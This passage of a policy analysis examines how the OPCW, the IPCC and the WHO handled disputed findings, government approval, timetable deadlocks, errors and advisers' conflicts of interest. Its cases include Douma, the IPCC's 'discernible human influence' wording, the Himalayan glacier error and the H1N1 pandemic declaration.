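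The division came quickly, though Russia and Syria did much to cause it. That November the five-yearly review conference could not agree on a final document. In *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, Sanders-Zakre (2018) put this down to disputes over Syria and attribution. In April 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023. The majority vote had allowed the work to continue, but the OPCW now relied on one bloc and its sympathisers to defend the findings.

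### Douma

The hardest test was an attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. Both camps committed themselves to an account of it before the OPCW had any evidence. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed sites in Syria on 14 April. Russia said the White Helmets, a rescue organisation with Western funding, had staged the attack. Inspectors reached the first site two weeks after the attack, by which time Syrian and Russian forces controlled the town.

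The Fact-Finding Mission reported on 1 March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, in Douma. Two yellow gas cylinders lay in apartment buildings, one on a roof terrace, and three outside experts calculated that the damage was consistent with a fall from a height. The mission had no mandate to name a culprit. But only the Syrian government and its allies flew aircraft over Douma, so anyone who accepted that the cylinders had fallen from the air could conclude that the government or its allies had dropped them.

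In May 2019 a group of academics critical of Western policy on Syria published a leaked engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson thought it more probable that someone had placed both cylinders by hand, which would mean the rebels had staged the scene. Later leaks showed that a second inspector had complained in June 2018 that a draft overstated the evidence for chlorine.

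Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, replied that Henderson's assessment pointed towards attribution and so was outside the mission's mandate. He said staff had advised Henderson to give it to the new team that would identify perpetrators. This answer was weak because the published report contained engineering studies of the same question that supported the opposite conclusion.

Arias also ordered an inquiry into the leak. It reported in February 2020 that both inspectors had breached confidentiality, that Henderson had played only a supporting role in the original investigation, and that the second inspector had left before most of the analysis was done. Arias said they were not whistle-blowers. Henderson disputed the inquiry's account of his role and put his case to a Security Council meeting that Russia had convened. The inquiry had looked into who broke the rules, so it did not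 test his engineering analysis.

A fuller answer came only on 27 January 2023, from the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force was responsible, and that at least one helicopter of an elite unit, the Tiger Forces, had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people whom the investigators identified by name (CNBC Africa's *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*). The team examined 70 samples, witness statements and satellite images. It also considered and rejected the claim that the White Helmets had staged the attack (German Federal Foreign Office's *Result of the OPCW investigation*, 2023).

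Syria had refused to work with the team. Its foreign ministry rejected the report as unscientific and complained that it ignored former OPCW inspectors. Russia repeated that the attack was staged. The published evidence for the air force's responsibility is strong, but outsiders cannot check all of it because the team withheld the names of witnesses and four suspected perpetrators.

### Whether to publish the dissent

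In March 2019, the OPCW could have printed Henderson's assessment as a dissenting statement, beside the three experts' calculations and the mission's reasons for preferring them. Russia would have quoted it the same day, and some governments would have found the report less convincing. Arias also had a fair concern about letting any employee attach a private opinion to an official finding.

Through the leak, Russia got the same document two months later and could also accuse the OPCW of concealing it. That accusation did more damage than the engineering disagreement, which concerned only the two cylinders. Concealment gives readers reason to wonder what else the OPCW has left out, and so to suspect more bias in all its reports. The OPCW's reply could not undo this because, after the leak, it looked like an excuse.

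Publication would not have persuaded Moscow or Damascus, which had called the attack staged before the OPCW had collected a sample. The leak seems to have done fairly little damage to the OPCW's standing among other governments. In the 2021 vote, nearly two years later, 15 states sided with Syria, compared with 24 in 2018, although abstentions rose from 26 to 34. The comparison is rough because the two motions were different. The leak probably did more damage to trust among the public and among those abstaining governments that wanted a reason to stay out of the quarrel.

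On balance, publishing the dissent early would probably have done less harm, provided that the OPCW gave the reasons on both sides. Readers of the WHO's SAGO report learnt that members had withdrawn but not why, so the record of dissent achieved little. The OPCW could have removed witnesses' details from an engineering argument fairly easily.

### Syria since December 2024

The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and its successor invited the inspectors back. In June 2026, Sampson reported on sites the old government had concealed (*Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition*). In July the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, according to the state news agency SANA (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). By September the inspectors had confirmed the destruction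 of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*). SANA said the weapons had never been declared (Hammoud, 2026, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*). In November the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

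The discoveries confirm that Assad's government lied about its stockpile, as OPCW staff had long suspected, and they weaken Russia's defence of that government. They do not settle what happened at Douma, because chlorine is a common industrial chemical and a hidden store of bombs cannot show how two gas cylinders reached an apartment block. The new government also gains by exposing its predecessor, so its statements need the same checks as Assad's did. Flight records and testimony from the helicopter crews would be better evidence, and the new government, which wants the answer known, can now provide them.

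## When governments approve the text and the timetable: the IPCC

The OPCW's investigators could blame the Syrian air force without asking Syria or Russia to agree to the wording. The IPCC's scientists have less freedom, because government delegates must agree on every sentence of a report's summary before it is published. A government that has approved the summary can hardly claim later that outsiders wrote it. But the same rule lets a few governments weaken a sentence or remove a figure. Since 2024 a minority of governments has also used the panel's practice of deciding by consensus to delay agreement on the timetable for its next reports.

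### From outline to approved summary

The IPCC's 195 member governments usually meet in plenary twice a year. They elect the chair and a bureau of scientists, decide which reports to commission, agree the outlines and set the budget. Each assessment takes five to seven years and has three main parts. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers the impacts of climate change and how to adapt to them, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. A synthesis report follows.

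Governments and accredited organisations nominate authors, and the bureau chooses among them based on region as well as expertise. Of the authors chosen for the next mitigation report, 52% come from developing countries, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025). The authors are unpaid, and they assess published research rather than doing their own. Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments comment on the second, and governments comment on the final draft of the summary.

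In the plenary, governments then "accept" the chapters, which can run to 2,000 pages or more, as a comprehensive and balanced account, without debating the text. They "approve" the summary for policymakers, a few dozen pages long, line by line. Delegates propose changes to the sentence on the screen, and the authors in the room say whether the new wording still matches the chapters. The plenary approves a sentence once nobody objects, and if an argument drags on, the chair sends the objectors and some of the authors away to find a compromise.

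Under IPCC rules, if governments cannot reach consensus on a report, the panel should explain their differing views and record them on request. If they cannot agree on a procedural question, it can follow the regulations of its parent body, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which allow votes. In practice, the panel has nearly always kept negotiating until everyone consents.

### The value and limits of consent

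The Quaker observers at the IPCC, the Friends World Committee for Consultation (2025), describe government approval of the summary as "a line of accountability". For example, the summary of the 2023 synthesis report, which governments adopted on 19 March 2023 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023*, 2023), begins by stating that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming". Saudi Arabia and Russia, which earn much of their income from oil and gas, are members of the panel and had both a motive to block that sentence and the power to do so. Their consent should therefore persuade a sceptical government more than the consent of a country with no reason to object.

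Because governments approve the text, negotiators also don't have to argue about the basic science again at the yearly climate summits. Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton geoscientist and long-time IPCC author, told Harvey and Schonhardt (2026), in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*, that the panel had won the trust of all governments, so they could negotiate based on the science.

A government can approve the IPCC's reports and later leave the panel. American delegates attended every plenary until 2025, but President Trump, who calls climate change a hoax, still ordered the country to withdraw. He could not plausibly say, however, that the United States had been shut out of the drafting.

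The IPCC's government approval sessions often run through the night, and the approved sentences can be vaguer than the underlying chapters. Outsiders may also suspect that diplomats have rewritten the science. Governments do not approve the UN AI Panel's text, so the panel avoids these problems but also gives up the benefit of approval.

### The "discernible human influence" of 1995

The best-known charge of rewriting came from critics who thought a change had overstated the science. In November 1995 governments met in Madrid to approve the physical science summary of the IPCC's second assessment. The hardest question was whether people had already changed the climate. Benjamin Santer of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California was the lead author of Chapter 8, which covered that question.

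The chapter relied largely on patterns of temperature change. A brighter sun should warm the upper atmosphere as well as the lower, whereas greenhouse gases should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere. Researchers had begun to compare these predicted patterns with temperature records, and the records increasingly matched the patterns expected from human causes. Scientists still knew too little about how much the climate varies on its own, so the evidence was suggestive but not conclusive.

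Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a strong statement. Delegates considered many adjectives before settling on "discernible", which the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, had suggested. The approved summary said that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on global climate. The IPCC had not said this before, and Harvey and Schonhardt count it among the first scientific bodies to do so.

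After Madrid, Santer revised Chapter 8, and the full report came out in 1996. That May, the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group, accused the IPCC of removing doubts from the chapter. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, repeated the charge in the *Wall Street Journal* on 12 June. He wrote that more than 15 sections had been changed or deleted after the scientists had accepted the text, and called it a "disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". One deleted sentence had said that none of the studies cited showed clear evidence linking the observed changes to greenhouse gases. Critics also pointed to a letter the US State Department had sent before Madrid, asking that authors adjust their chapters after the meeting.

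Santer and about 40 colleagues replied in the same newspaper two weeks later. They said the changes responded to comments from governments and scientists, including some made in Madrid, and that the IPCC's rules required authors to take such comments into account. Santer had cut a concluding summary because no other chapter had one. The revised chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length, and its main conclusion had hardly changed. The October 1995 draft, written before the Madrid meeting, had already said that the results, taken together, pointed towards a human influence on climate.

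That draft is the strongest evidence against the charge, because it shows that the diplomats did not supply the finding. The critics did have a point about procedure. The historian Paul Edwards and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who later studied the affair, found that the rules did not say clearly when a chapter became final. Schneider was an IPCC author, so he was criticizing his own side. The panel later tightened its procedures and appointed review editors to check that authors deal properly with comments.

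The Global Climate Coalition's members sold or burned fossil fuels, and governments were then negotiating what became the Kyoto Protocol, so the coalition would probably have attacked the finding whatever Santer had done. A clear cut-off date and a published list of changes would still have given it much less to criticize. Later assessments have supported Chapter 8. The IPCC called a dominant human role in recent warming "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. Governments approved each of these statements line by line, so the procedure has not stopped the panel from reaching stronger conclusions as the evidence grew.

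### The missing figures of 2014

The other well-known dispute took place in Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved the mitigation summary of the fifth assessment. The draft included figures that sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed how each group's emissions had grown. Emissions from upper-middle-income countries, above all China, had roughly doubled in twenty years and nearly caught up with those of high-income countries.

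Governments argued over how the figures grouped countries, though nobody seriously disputed the numbers. The UN climate convention of 1992 divides the world into developed countries, which must act first, and everyone else. The Paris conference was a year away and was to settle who should do what, and many developing countries feared that the figures would help rich governments replace that division with one based on income. This would separate China from poorer countries and put Saudi Arabia, which the convention treats as a developing country, among the rich. After long arguments, the governments agreed to remove the figures and the accompanying text. The underlying report, including its longer technical summary, kept the material.

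IPCC authors drew different lessons in *Science* that July. David Victor, who had coordinated the opening chapter, and two colleagues regretted that governments had cut useful facts about groups of countries, because such grouping is one of the main ways to make sense of emissions data. Navroz Dubash and two other authors replied in effect that no grouping is neutral. A chart of current emissions by income emphasizes China's growth, while a chart of emissions per person or since 1850 gives more weight to Europe and North America. They thought the report's authors should have foreseen the quarrel and presented the data in several ways.

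Dubash's group gives the better practical advice, because it would have been harder to call a summary with three charts an attack on one bloc. But that might not have been enough. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had coordinated the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that governments had cut that part of the summary by about three-quarters. Little was left except statements that no government could object to. Stavins thought that delegates who were also negotiating a climate treaty had a conflict of interest when editing text about treaties.

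Pressure to cut text comes from more than one side. In 2025 Saudi Arabia wanted a planned report on carbon removal to cover methods that take carbon dioxide out of the sea. Small island and European states feared that this would encourage harmful experiments. Carbon Brief reports that governments agreed to the outline only after removing the chapter on these methods.

### Six sessions without a timetable

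The seventh assessment began in July 2023. Governments agreed in January 2024 that its synthesis report should appear by late 2029. But they failed to agree on dates for the three working group reports at sessions in Istanbul and Sofia in 2024, Hangzhou and Lima in 2025, and Bangkok and Addis Ababa in 2026. The Hangzhou session closed more than 30 hours late, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Governments had settled the schedules for the two previous assessments with little difficulty.

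The quarrel is about the global stocktake, in which countries assess their collective progress under the Paris Agreement every five years. The first stocktake ended in 2023 and drew on the IPCC's sixth assessment. The second will end at COP33, the UN climate summit in late 2028. Its technical phase, when officials and experts examine the evidence, will end that June.

IPCC cycles last about seven years, so they fall out of sync with a stocktake held every five years. The panel anticipated this in 2017 and considered shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with interim updates, or keeping seven and adding special reports for the stocktake. The group it set up to choose could not agree, as Bomzan (2026) reports in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. Bomzan was writing for the Third World Network, an organization sympathetic to many of the developing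 countries' arguments.

In Addis Ababa, delegates had seven options on the table by the second-last day and cut them to four.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation | Reports due before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

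Under all four options, only the physical science report would appear before the technical phase ends in June 2028. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed publishing all three reports between February and April 2028, but the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, already treated that as no longer feasible in an options paper. The remaining dispute was whether ministers at COP33 would have the reports on impacts and mitigation when they drew their conclusions.

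### The case for 2028

Most governments, including the small island states, many of the least developed countries and most of Europe, want all three reports in time for the summit. Many of these governments belong to the High Ambition Coalition, an alliance formed during the Paris negotiations. From the physical science report alone, ministers would learn how fast the world is warming but little about what adaptation costs or which emissions cuts work. Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*, adds that governments could enter the next phase of climate action without consensus on how far some warming can be reversed.

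Countries are due to submit new national targets around 2030. The Brussels Times' *UN fails to agree on climate science report* (2026) quotes the French climate envoy, Benoît Faraco, warning of "costly lost time". Vanuatu argued in Lima that delay would itself undermine inclusion, because countries would enter important international meetings without the scientific information they needed. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state told Keating that it was a "travesty" for a handful of countries to keep holding up science that would help save lives.

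Supporters of 2028 also say their schedule is not unusually fast. Antigua and Barbuda noted that a cycle of about six and a half years would match the last two. In Lima, the scientists leading the working groups lengthened the review periods and moved the impacts report from June to July 2028 and the mitigation report from July to September. Grenada called the result a "compromise of a compromise".

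### The case for 2029

India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya have led the opposition, with support from Algeria, South Africa and a growing number of other developing countries. They favour something like option 3. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, which leaves less than three years before the stocktake's technical phase ends. Drafts of different reports would be out for review at the same time, and approval sessions would be only months apart. A government with a large climate ministry can put a separate team on each report, but one with a small ministry may have only a few officials to cover all three as well as the UN climate talks.

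Because the IPCC works by consent, governments that could not review the drafts properly will either approve findings they do not understand or object to them at the last minute. Researchers in developing countries also need time to publish work that IPCC authors can cite. Kenya called a slower timetable a "great equaliser", and *Kenya Says IPCC Report Delay Debate Is About Capacity, Not Politics* (Matiashe, 2026) quotes its officials as saying that the issue was capacity.

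India also argues on principle that the IPCC's job is to give rigorous information about global warming as a whole, and that the stocktake is "extraneous" to that. No IPCC rule requires the two timetables to match. Russia argued that publishing the reports later would carry little risk of losing authors or relying on outdated research.

A delay would also do less damage than its critics sometimes suggest, because governments could still use a mitigation report published in July 2029 to prepare their 2030 targets. But the report would miss the collective judgement at COP33, and the next such judgement would not come until 2033.

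### Capacity or obstruction

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted in Lima that both sides appeal to inclusion. Kenya's appeal is hard to dismiss as self-interest, because the country gets most of its electricity from renewable sources. Saudi Arabia and Russia have an obvious interest in a weaker stocktake, and their conduct gives reason for suspicion.

The timetable was not on the provisional agenda for the March 2026 meeting in Bangkok, so some governments with little money stayed away and others sent delegates with no authority to discuss it. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia, India and several others then had it added on the first day. Countries worried about inclusion might have been expected to wait until the absent governments could take part. Saudi Arabia also opposed a European proposal that meeting records name the countries that speak, which would have made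 it easier to see who was blocking what.

The best test of whether an objection is sincere is whether it weakens when the problem is reduced. The longer reviews and wider gaps in the timetable offered in Lima won over hardly any of the objectors. Many states with even fewer officials than Kenya or India had asked for the faster schedule. Lindsey Fielder-Cook of the Quaker UN Office, who watched the Lima talks, thought the blocking governments had genuine concerns about fairness in climate modelling and about how little the scientists in charge had engaged with them. But she suspected that some of their complaints about timing hid other motives.

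The coalition is probably mixed. Kenya and several other African governments want more time for the reasons they give, while Saudi Arabia and Russia gain from a delay whatever its reason. The IPCC's own conduct has helped hold the two groups together. When it moved the December 2026 talks online, more than 30 African governments warned of unreliable electricity and connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Keating that fewer than ten African countries were able to take part. When the Addis Ababa session overran, the states that had to leave and so lost their say were mostly small, vulnerable ones that favoured 2028 (Al-Monitor's *UN climate panel head wants swift end to deadlock* (2026)).

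In principle, the panel could put the timetable to a vote under the WMO's regulations, and the governments favouring 2028 would probably win. The division that followed the OPCW's 2018 vote suggests why it has not tried. The IPCC would also still need the losing governments to approve its summaries, and they could retaliate by contesting the text line by line.

### The American exit

The United States had stopped taking part before Trump signed the withdrawal memorandum on 7 January 2026. It missed the Hangzhou session in early 2025, its first absence since the panel began in 1988, and then the Lima session. NASA ended the contract for the office that supported the mitigation working group and abolished the post of its chief scientist, Katherine Calvin, a co-chair of that group. There is no treaty to leave, since any member of the UN or the WMO may take part. The IPCC replied that participation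 was open "with or without a formal announcement".

The loss of American funding is considerable. Harvey and Schonhardt report that the United States gave about $1.8 million in 2024, while Germany, the next largest donor, gave $383,000. Keating puts the American share of voluntary contributions over the panel's history at about 30%. The panel started 2025 with 17.8 million Swiss francs in its trust fund, and by the end of June it had received another 1.2 million and spent 2.9 million. Other governments made up the difference when Trump stopped payments in 2017, and Sweden has promised to raise its contribution by 150%.

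The IPCC lost fewer American scientists than it might have. The State Department nominated no authors, so American universities formed an alliance that put forward 282 people, and the IPCC accepted 63 of them. The alliance and private donors now pay travel costs that the government used to cover. But far fewer scientists came forward from federal agencies such as NASA, which hold much of the country's climate expertise.

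The United States will probably have no delegates present when governments approve the next IPCC summaries. A future president could rejoin at once, but would inherit findings that American officials had neither questioned nor accepted. Their absence matters more for trust than the loss of American funding, because line-by-line approval builds trust only among the governments that take part.

### A budget without a timetable

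By the autumn of 2026 the timetable and the budget had become one dispute. Some governments rejected spending plans because they implied a publication date those governments opposed. Saudi Arabia had warned in Bangkok that postponing the timetable could endanger the budget, and in Addis Ababa governments agreed on neither. The American exit had drained the fund, but the immediate danger was that, without an approved budget, the secretariat could not use the money it already had to pay for author meetings, plenaries or its own running costs after 31 December.

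Governments met again online from 1 December and reached a deal early on 4 December. The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief reported that Robert Vautard, a French scientist who co-chairs the physical science group, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would go on under very difficult conditions. The agreement covers only part of the 2027 budget, and Skea described it as a "severe compromise". The volunteer authors still do not know when their work will be due.

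Governments postponed the decision on the timetable to their next in-person meeting, in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said in April 2026 that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted 2029 have largely got their way, although the panel has never agreed to that date.

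## Errors, conflicts of interest and how bodies repaired them

Governments started most of the IPCC's quarrels over summaries and timetables, but its own authors made its best-known mistake. In 2007 Working Group II, which covers the impacts of climate change, wrongly warned that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The warning took up one paragraph of a 938-page volume and drew little attention for two years.

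### How the date got into the report

The paragraph cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley, Kargel, Kaser and colleagues, 2010) traced the claim further back. WWF had relied on a 1999 story in the magazine *New Scientist* about an unpublished study by the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. That study gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance and did not compare them with glaciers elsewhere.

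The paragraph also included a forecast that the ice would shrink from 500,000 square kilometres to 100,000 by 2035, although Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres. These figures probably came from a 1996 paper on all the world's glaciers, which gave the year as 2350. To vanish by 2035, the Himalayan ice would have had to melt 25 times as fast as it did between 1960 and 1999.

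The IPCC keeps its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders could later see what had gone wrong. A committee of scientists went through them for *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies. Six experts had read the first draft of the section without criticising it. On the second draft, David Saltz of Ben-Gurion University asked how 100,000 square kilometres of ice could remain if the glaciers were going to disappear. The authors noted "Missed to clarify this one" and left the text unchanged. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University pointed to research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalayas were growing. The authors replied that they had been unable to get the papers.

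In comments on the draft summary for policymakers, India's government called the claim "very drastic" and asked the IPCC to support it with a reference or delete it. The final summary left out the date, but it remained in the chapter and the technical summary, which governments do not approve line by line.

Another volume of the same assessment already contained sound projections. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, pointed out that Working Group I had written a 45-page chapter on glaciers, snow and ice. Georg Kaser, who co-wrote that chapter, was the first to spot the Himalayan error. IPCC rules already required authors to check the quality of unpublished sources and mark them in the references, but when the InterAcademy committee searched the reports, it found few sources marked.

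### India's challenge and the chair's reply

In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper by the glaciologist Vijay Raina, who saw no evidence that climate change had caused abnormal melting in the Himalayas. The minister, Jairam Ramesh, accused the IPCC of being "alarmist", according to Oneindia (2010). The IPCC's Indian chair, Rajendra Pachauri, called Raina's paper "voodoo science" and complained that it lacked peer review. He also called the ministry's position "extremely arrogant", according to Carbon Brief.

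Raina's paper also had faults. Cogley and colleagues rejected its suggestion that the glaciers were still responding to the climate of up to 15,000 years ago. But India was right about the IPCC's date, which had not been peer reviewed either.

On 20 January 2010 the IPCC (2010) admitted that the paragraph contained "poorly substantiated estimates" and regretted that its authors had not followed the rules. It stood by its broader conclusion that glaciers would lose mass faster during this century. The InterAcademy Council committee found this response slow and inadequate. It came more than a month after the error became widely known and did not say whether the IPCC would correct the text. IPCC leaders explained that their main communications post was vacant and that the responsible working group had disbanded. Pachauri later apologised, but some prominent supporters of climate action, including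 the head of Greenpeace in Britain, called for his resignation.

If the IPCC had checked the source in November and withdrawn the date, the story would probably have been small. Pachauri attacked the ministry first, which made a mistaken citation look like a cover-up.

### The East Anglia emails

The glacier dispute coincided with a larger scandal. In November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen climate summit, someone published more than 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. The unit maintains one of the main records of global temperature, and several of its scientists had written for the IPCC. The police concluded in 2012 that outsiders had broken into the university's computers, but never identified them.

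Critics accused the scientists of manipulating data, keeping opponents' papers out of journals and IPCC reports, and withholding information from people with a legal right to it. They most often quoted a 1999 email in which the unit's director, Phil Jones, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in some tree-ring measurements, which suggested cooling after about 1960 while thermometers showed warming, but people could easily take it to mean a decline in temperature. Jones had joined thermometer readings to the tree-ring curve for the cover of a WMO brochure without saying so clearly. In another email he told a colleague that they would keep two papers out of the IPCC's next report "somehow".

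Three British inquiries reported in 2010. A House of Commons committee found no reason to doubt Jones's honesty but criticised the unit's culture of withholding data. A panel under Lord Oxburgh, a geologist, read 11 of the unit's papers and found no deliberate malpractice. It was surprised that scientists who depended so heavily on statistics had not worked more closely with statisticians.

Sir Muir Russell, a former civil servant, led the longest inquiry. In less than two days, his team downloaded public temperature data and wrote its own program to analyse them. The result closely matched the unit's record, so the unit could not have invented the warming or stopped others from checking it. The two papers Jones wanted to exclude did appear in the IPCC report. But Russell called the brochure graph misleading and found that the unit had consistently failed to be open. Britain's information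 regulator also concluded that the university had mishandled requests for information, but too much time had passed to prosecute.

The university had commissioned both the Oxburgh and Russell inquiries, and critics objected to some of their members. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, left Russell's team on the day it launched because he had already defended the scientists in an interview. The Commons committee later complained that nobody had properly investigated an email in which Jones asked colleagues to delete messages about the IPCC. Russell's test of the temperature record was more persuasive than the inquiries' verdicts on the scientists' character, because a sceptic could repeat it.

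### What the academies recommended and what the IPCC did

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council to review the IPCC's procedures, but not its climate science. The 12-member review committee included scientists from China, India, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa and the United States. The UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's parent bodies, paid most of the cost, but the academies chose the members. Pachauri therefore had less control over his reviewers than Tedros later had over the panel that examined the WHO's response to COVID-19. The committee reported in August that the IPCC had been successful overall but needed fundamental changes to its management.

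Until 2011, the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors. Critics had questioned Pachauri's posts with energy companies, and the committee did not investigate them. The accountants KPMG had found that the companies' payments went to his research institute and not to him, but the institute had commissioned the inquiry. The policy adopted in 2011 distinguishes a conflict of interest, where someone could gain materially from a finding, from a bias, meaning a strongly held view. The IPCC tries to remove conflicts and to balance biases by choosing authors with different views.

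The committee also discussed how to correct published errors but made no explicit recommendation. The IPCC drew up its own error protocol in 2011 and later amended it (IPCC, 2013). Anyone who suspects an error writes to the Secretariat. The scientists who now lead the relevant working group decide whether to pursue the claim and consult the original authors. If the authors deny the error, a small review group examines it, and the chair can then appoint at least three experts who worked on neither the old assessment nor the current one. If the dispute remains unresolved, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum" that describes it and leaves it to a later assessment. Most steps have a two-month limit, so a disputed claim could take eight months or more.

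The protocol covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had. Nobody may use it to add later research or a new interpretation (IPCC, 2024), which stops critics from reopening every judgement. The panel does use the protocol, and its *Errata & Citations* page lists corrections as recent as October 2025, as well as a January 2023 correction to a report published in 2005.

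Unpublished sources were harder to handle. In the IPCC's 2001 assessment, journal articles made up 84% of the references in the physical science volume, but only 59% in the volume on impacts and 36% in the volume on mitigation. Much of what governments want to know about farming or energy appears only in reports by official agencies, companies and charities. The committee therefore asked for clearer rules and better enforcement instead of a ban. The IPCC's revised rules exclude blogs and broadcasts and generally rule out newspapers and magazines. These rules would have excluded the *New Scientist* story, but the IPCC had cited WWF, so someone would still have had to check WWF's source.

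The committee also criticised the IPCC's confidence language. Working Group II had attached "high confidence", meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being right, to statements with little evidence behind them. Some were too vague to be proved wrong. The committee wanted every working group to describe the amount of evidence and the agreement among experts, and to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes. The IPCC's new guidance largely followed this advice. It kept the word "confidence" but no longer tied it to numerical odds.

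The IPCC resisted some of the management changes the academies proposed. It set up an executive committee but left out the three independent members they had wanted. It also kept an appointed head of its Secretariat, in line with UN practice, instead of electing a scientist as executive director. It limited its chair to one term, but only from the next election, so Pachauri stayed until 2015.

### Public opinion and governments

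Public trust fell in some surveys and held steady in others. A poll of 1,001 British adults commissioned by the BBC in February 2010 found that 25% did not think global warming was happening, up from 15% the previous November. Yet 73% of those who had heard about flaws in climate science said the coverage had not changed their view of the risks.

In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues compared surveys of 2,164 American adults in 2008 and 1,001 in the winter of 2009–10. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, and the share who trusted scientists on the subject fell from 83% to 74%. Trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. The recession probably also contributed to the fall in belief.

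Jon Krosnick of Stanford University surveyed 1,000 American adults in June 2010 and found that about 71% trusted environmental scientists at least moderately, compared with 68% in 2008, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Only 9% had heard of the emails and concluded that climate scientists were untrustworthy, and 13% drew that conclusion from the IPCC's errors. The two American studies asked different questions at different times, so they don't directly contradict each other. Neither measured trust in the IPCC before and after the scandals.

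Governments reacted mainly according to their existing interests. Saudi Arabia's chief climate negotiator, Mohammad al-Sabban, told the BBC in December 2009 that the stolen emails showed no link between human activity and climate change. Saudi Arabia had already resisted such a link in 1995. Yet in 2013 it joined the other governments in approving the IPCC's much firmer wording. In February 2011 the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding the IPCC, but the bill did not become law.

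India had the most legitimate complaint. Governance Now's *Pachauri a climate evangelist, says Jairam* (2010) reported signs in February that the ministry would withdraw its funding from the IPCC. Ramesh said that India could not depend only on the IPCC and promoted a national assessment network of 125 institutions. According to The Hindu, India had launched the network the previous October, before the glacier error became a scandal, so the error strengthened an existing plan. The network soon had trouble getting data from Indian government agencies. Grootes's *India backs embattled IPCC chief* (2010) reported that by September India's government was again expressing full support for Pachauri. India had a real stake in the panel and its complaint was correct, and it stayed in the panel after the complaint led to reform.

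### The WHO's influenza advisers

The WHO faced a dispute over money at about the same time. It declared an influenza pandemic on 11 June 2009, after the new H1N1 strain spread from North America to several other regions. Some European governments had vaccine purchase contracts that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. The disease was milder than many had feared, and governments were left with millions of unused doses.

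In June 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, published in the medical journal *BMJ*, that three scientists who had helped to write the WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic vaccines and antiviral drugs had done paid work for companies that made these products. The scientists had declared these ties in other publications, but the WHO had not mentioned them. The WHO had also named only the chair of the emergency committee that advised it on the pandemic, saying that secrecy protected members from outside pressure. It published the full list of members and their declared interests only in August 2010, when the pandemic was over.

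Critics also noticed that in May 2009 the WHO had removed a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website. Its formal criteria for declaring a pandemic already depended on how widely a virus spread, not on how many people it killed. But the WHO did not explain the edit well, and some people suspected that it had loosened the criteria to help the vaccine industry.

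An international review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in May 2011 that it had found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. But it thought that secrecy was unsuitable for an emergency committee that served for many months, and that the WHO needed stronger and more open procedures for handling conflicts of interest. The WHO now publishes the names of its emergency committee members and summaries of relevant interests.

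The WHO's Director-General had appointed Fineberg's committee, so its criticisms are more credible than its reassurance. The inquiry did not show that different advisers would have recommended against declaring a pandemic. The WHO lost trust mainly by hiding ties that it could easily have published, or avoided by choosing other experts.

### Three ways to handle experts' interests

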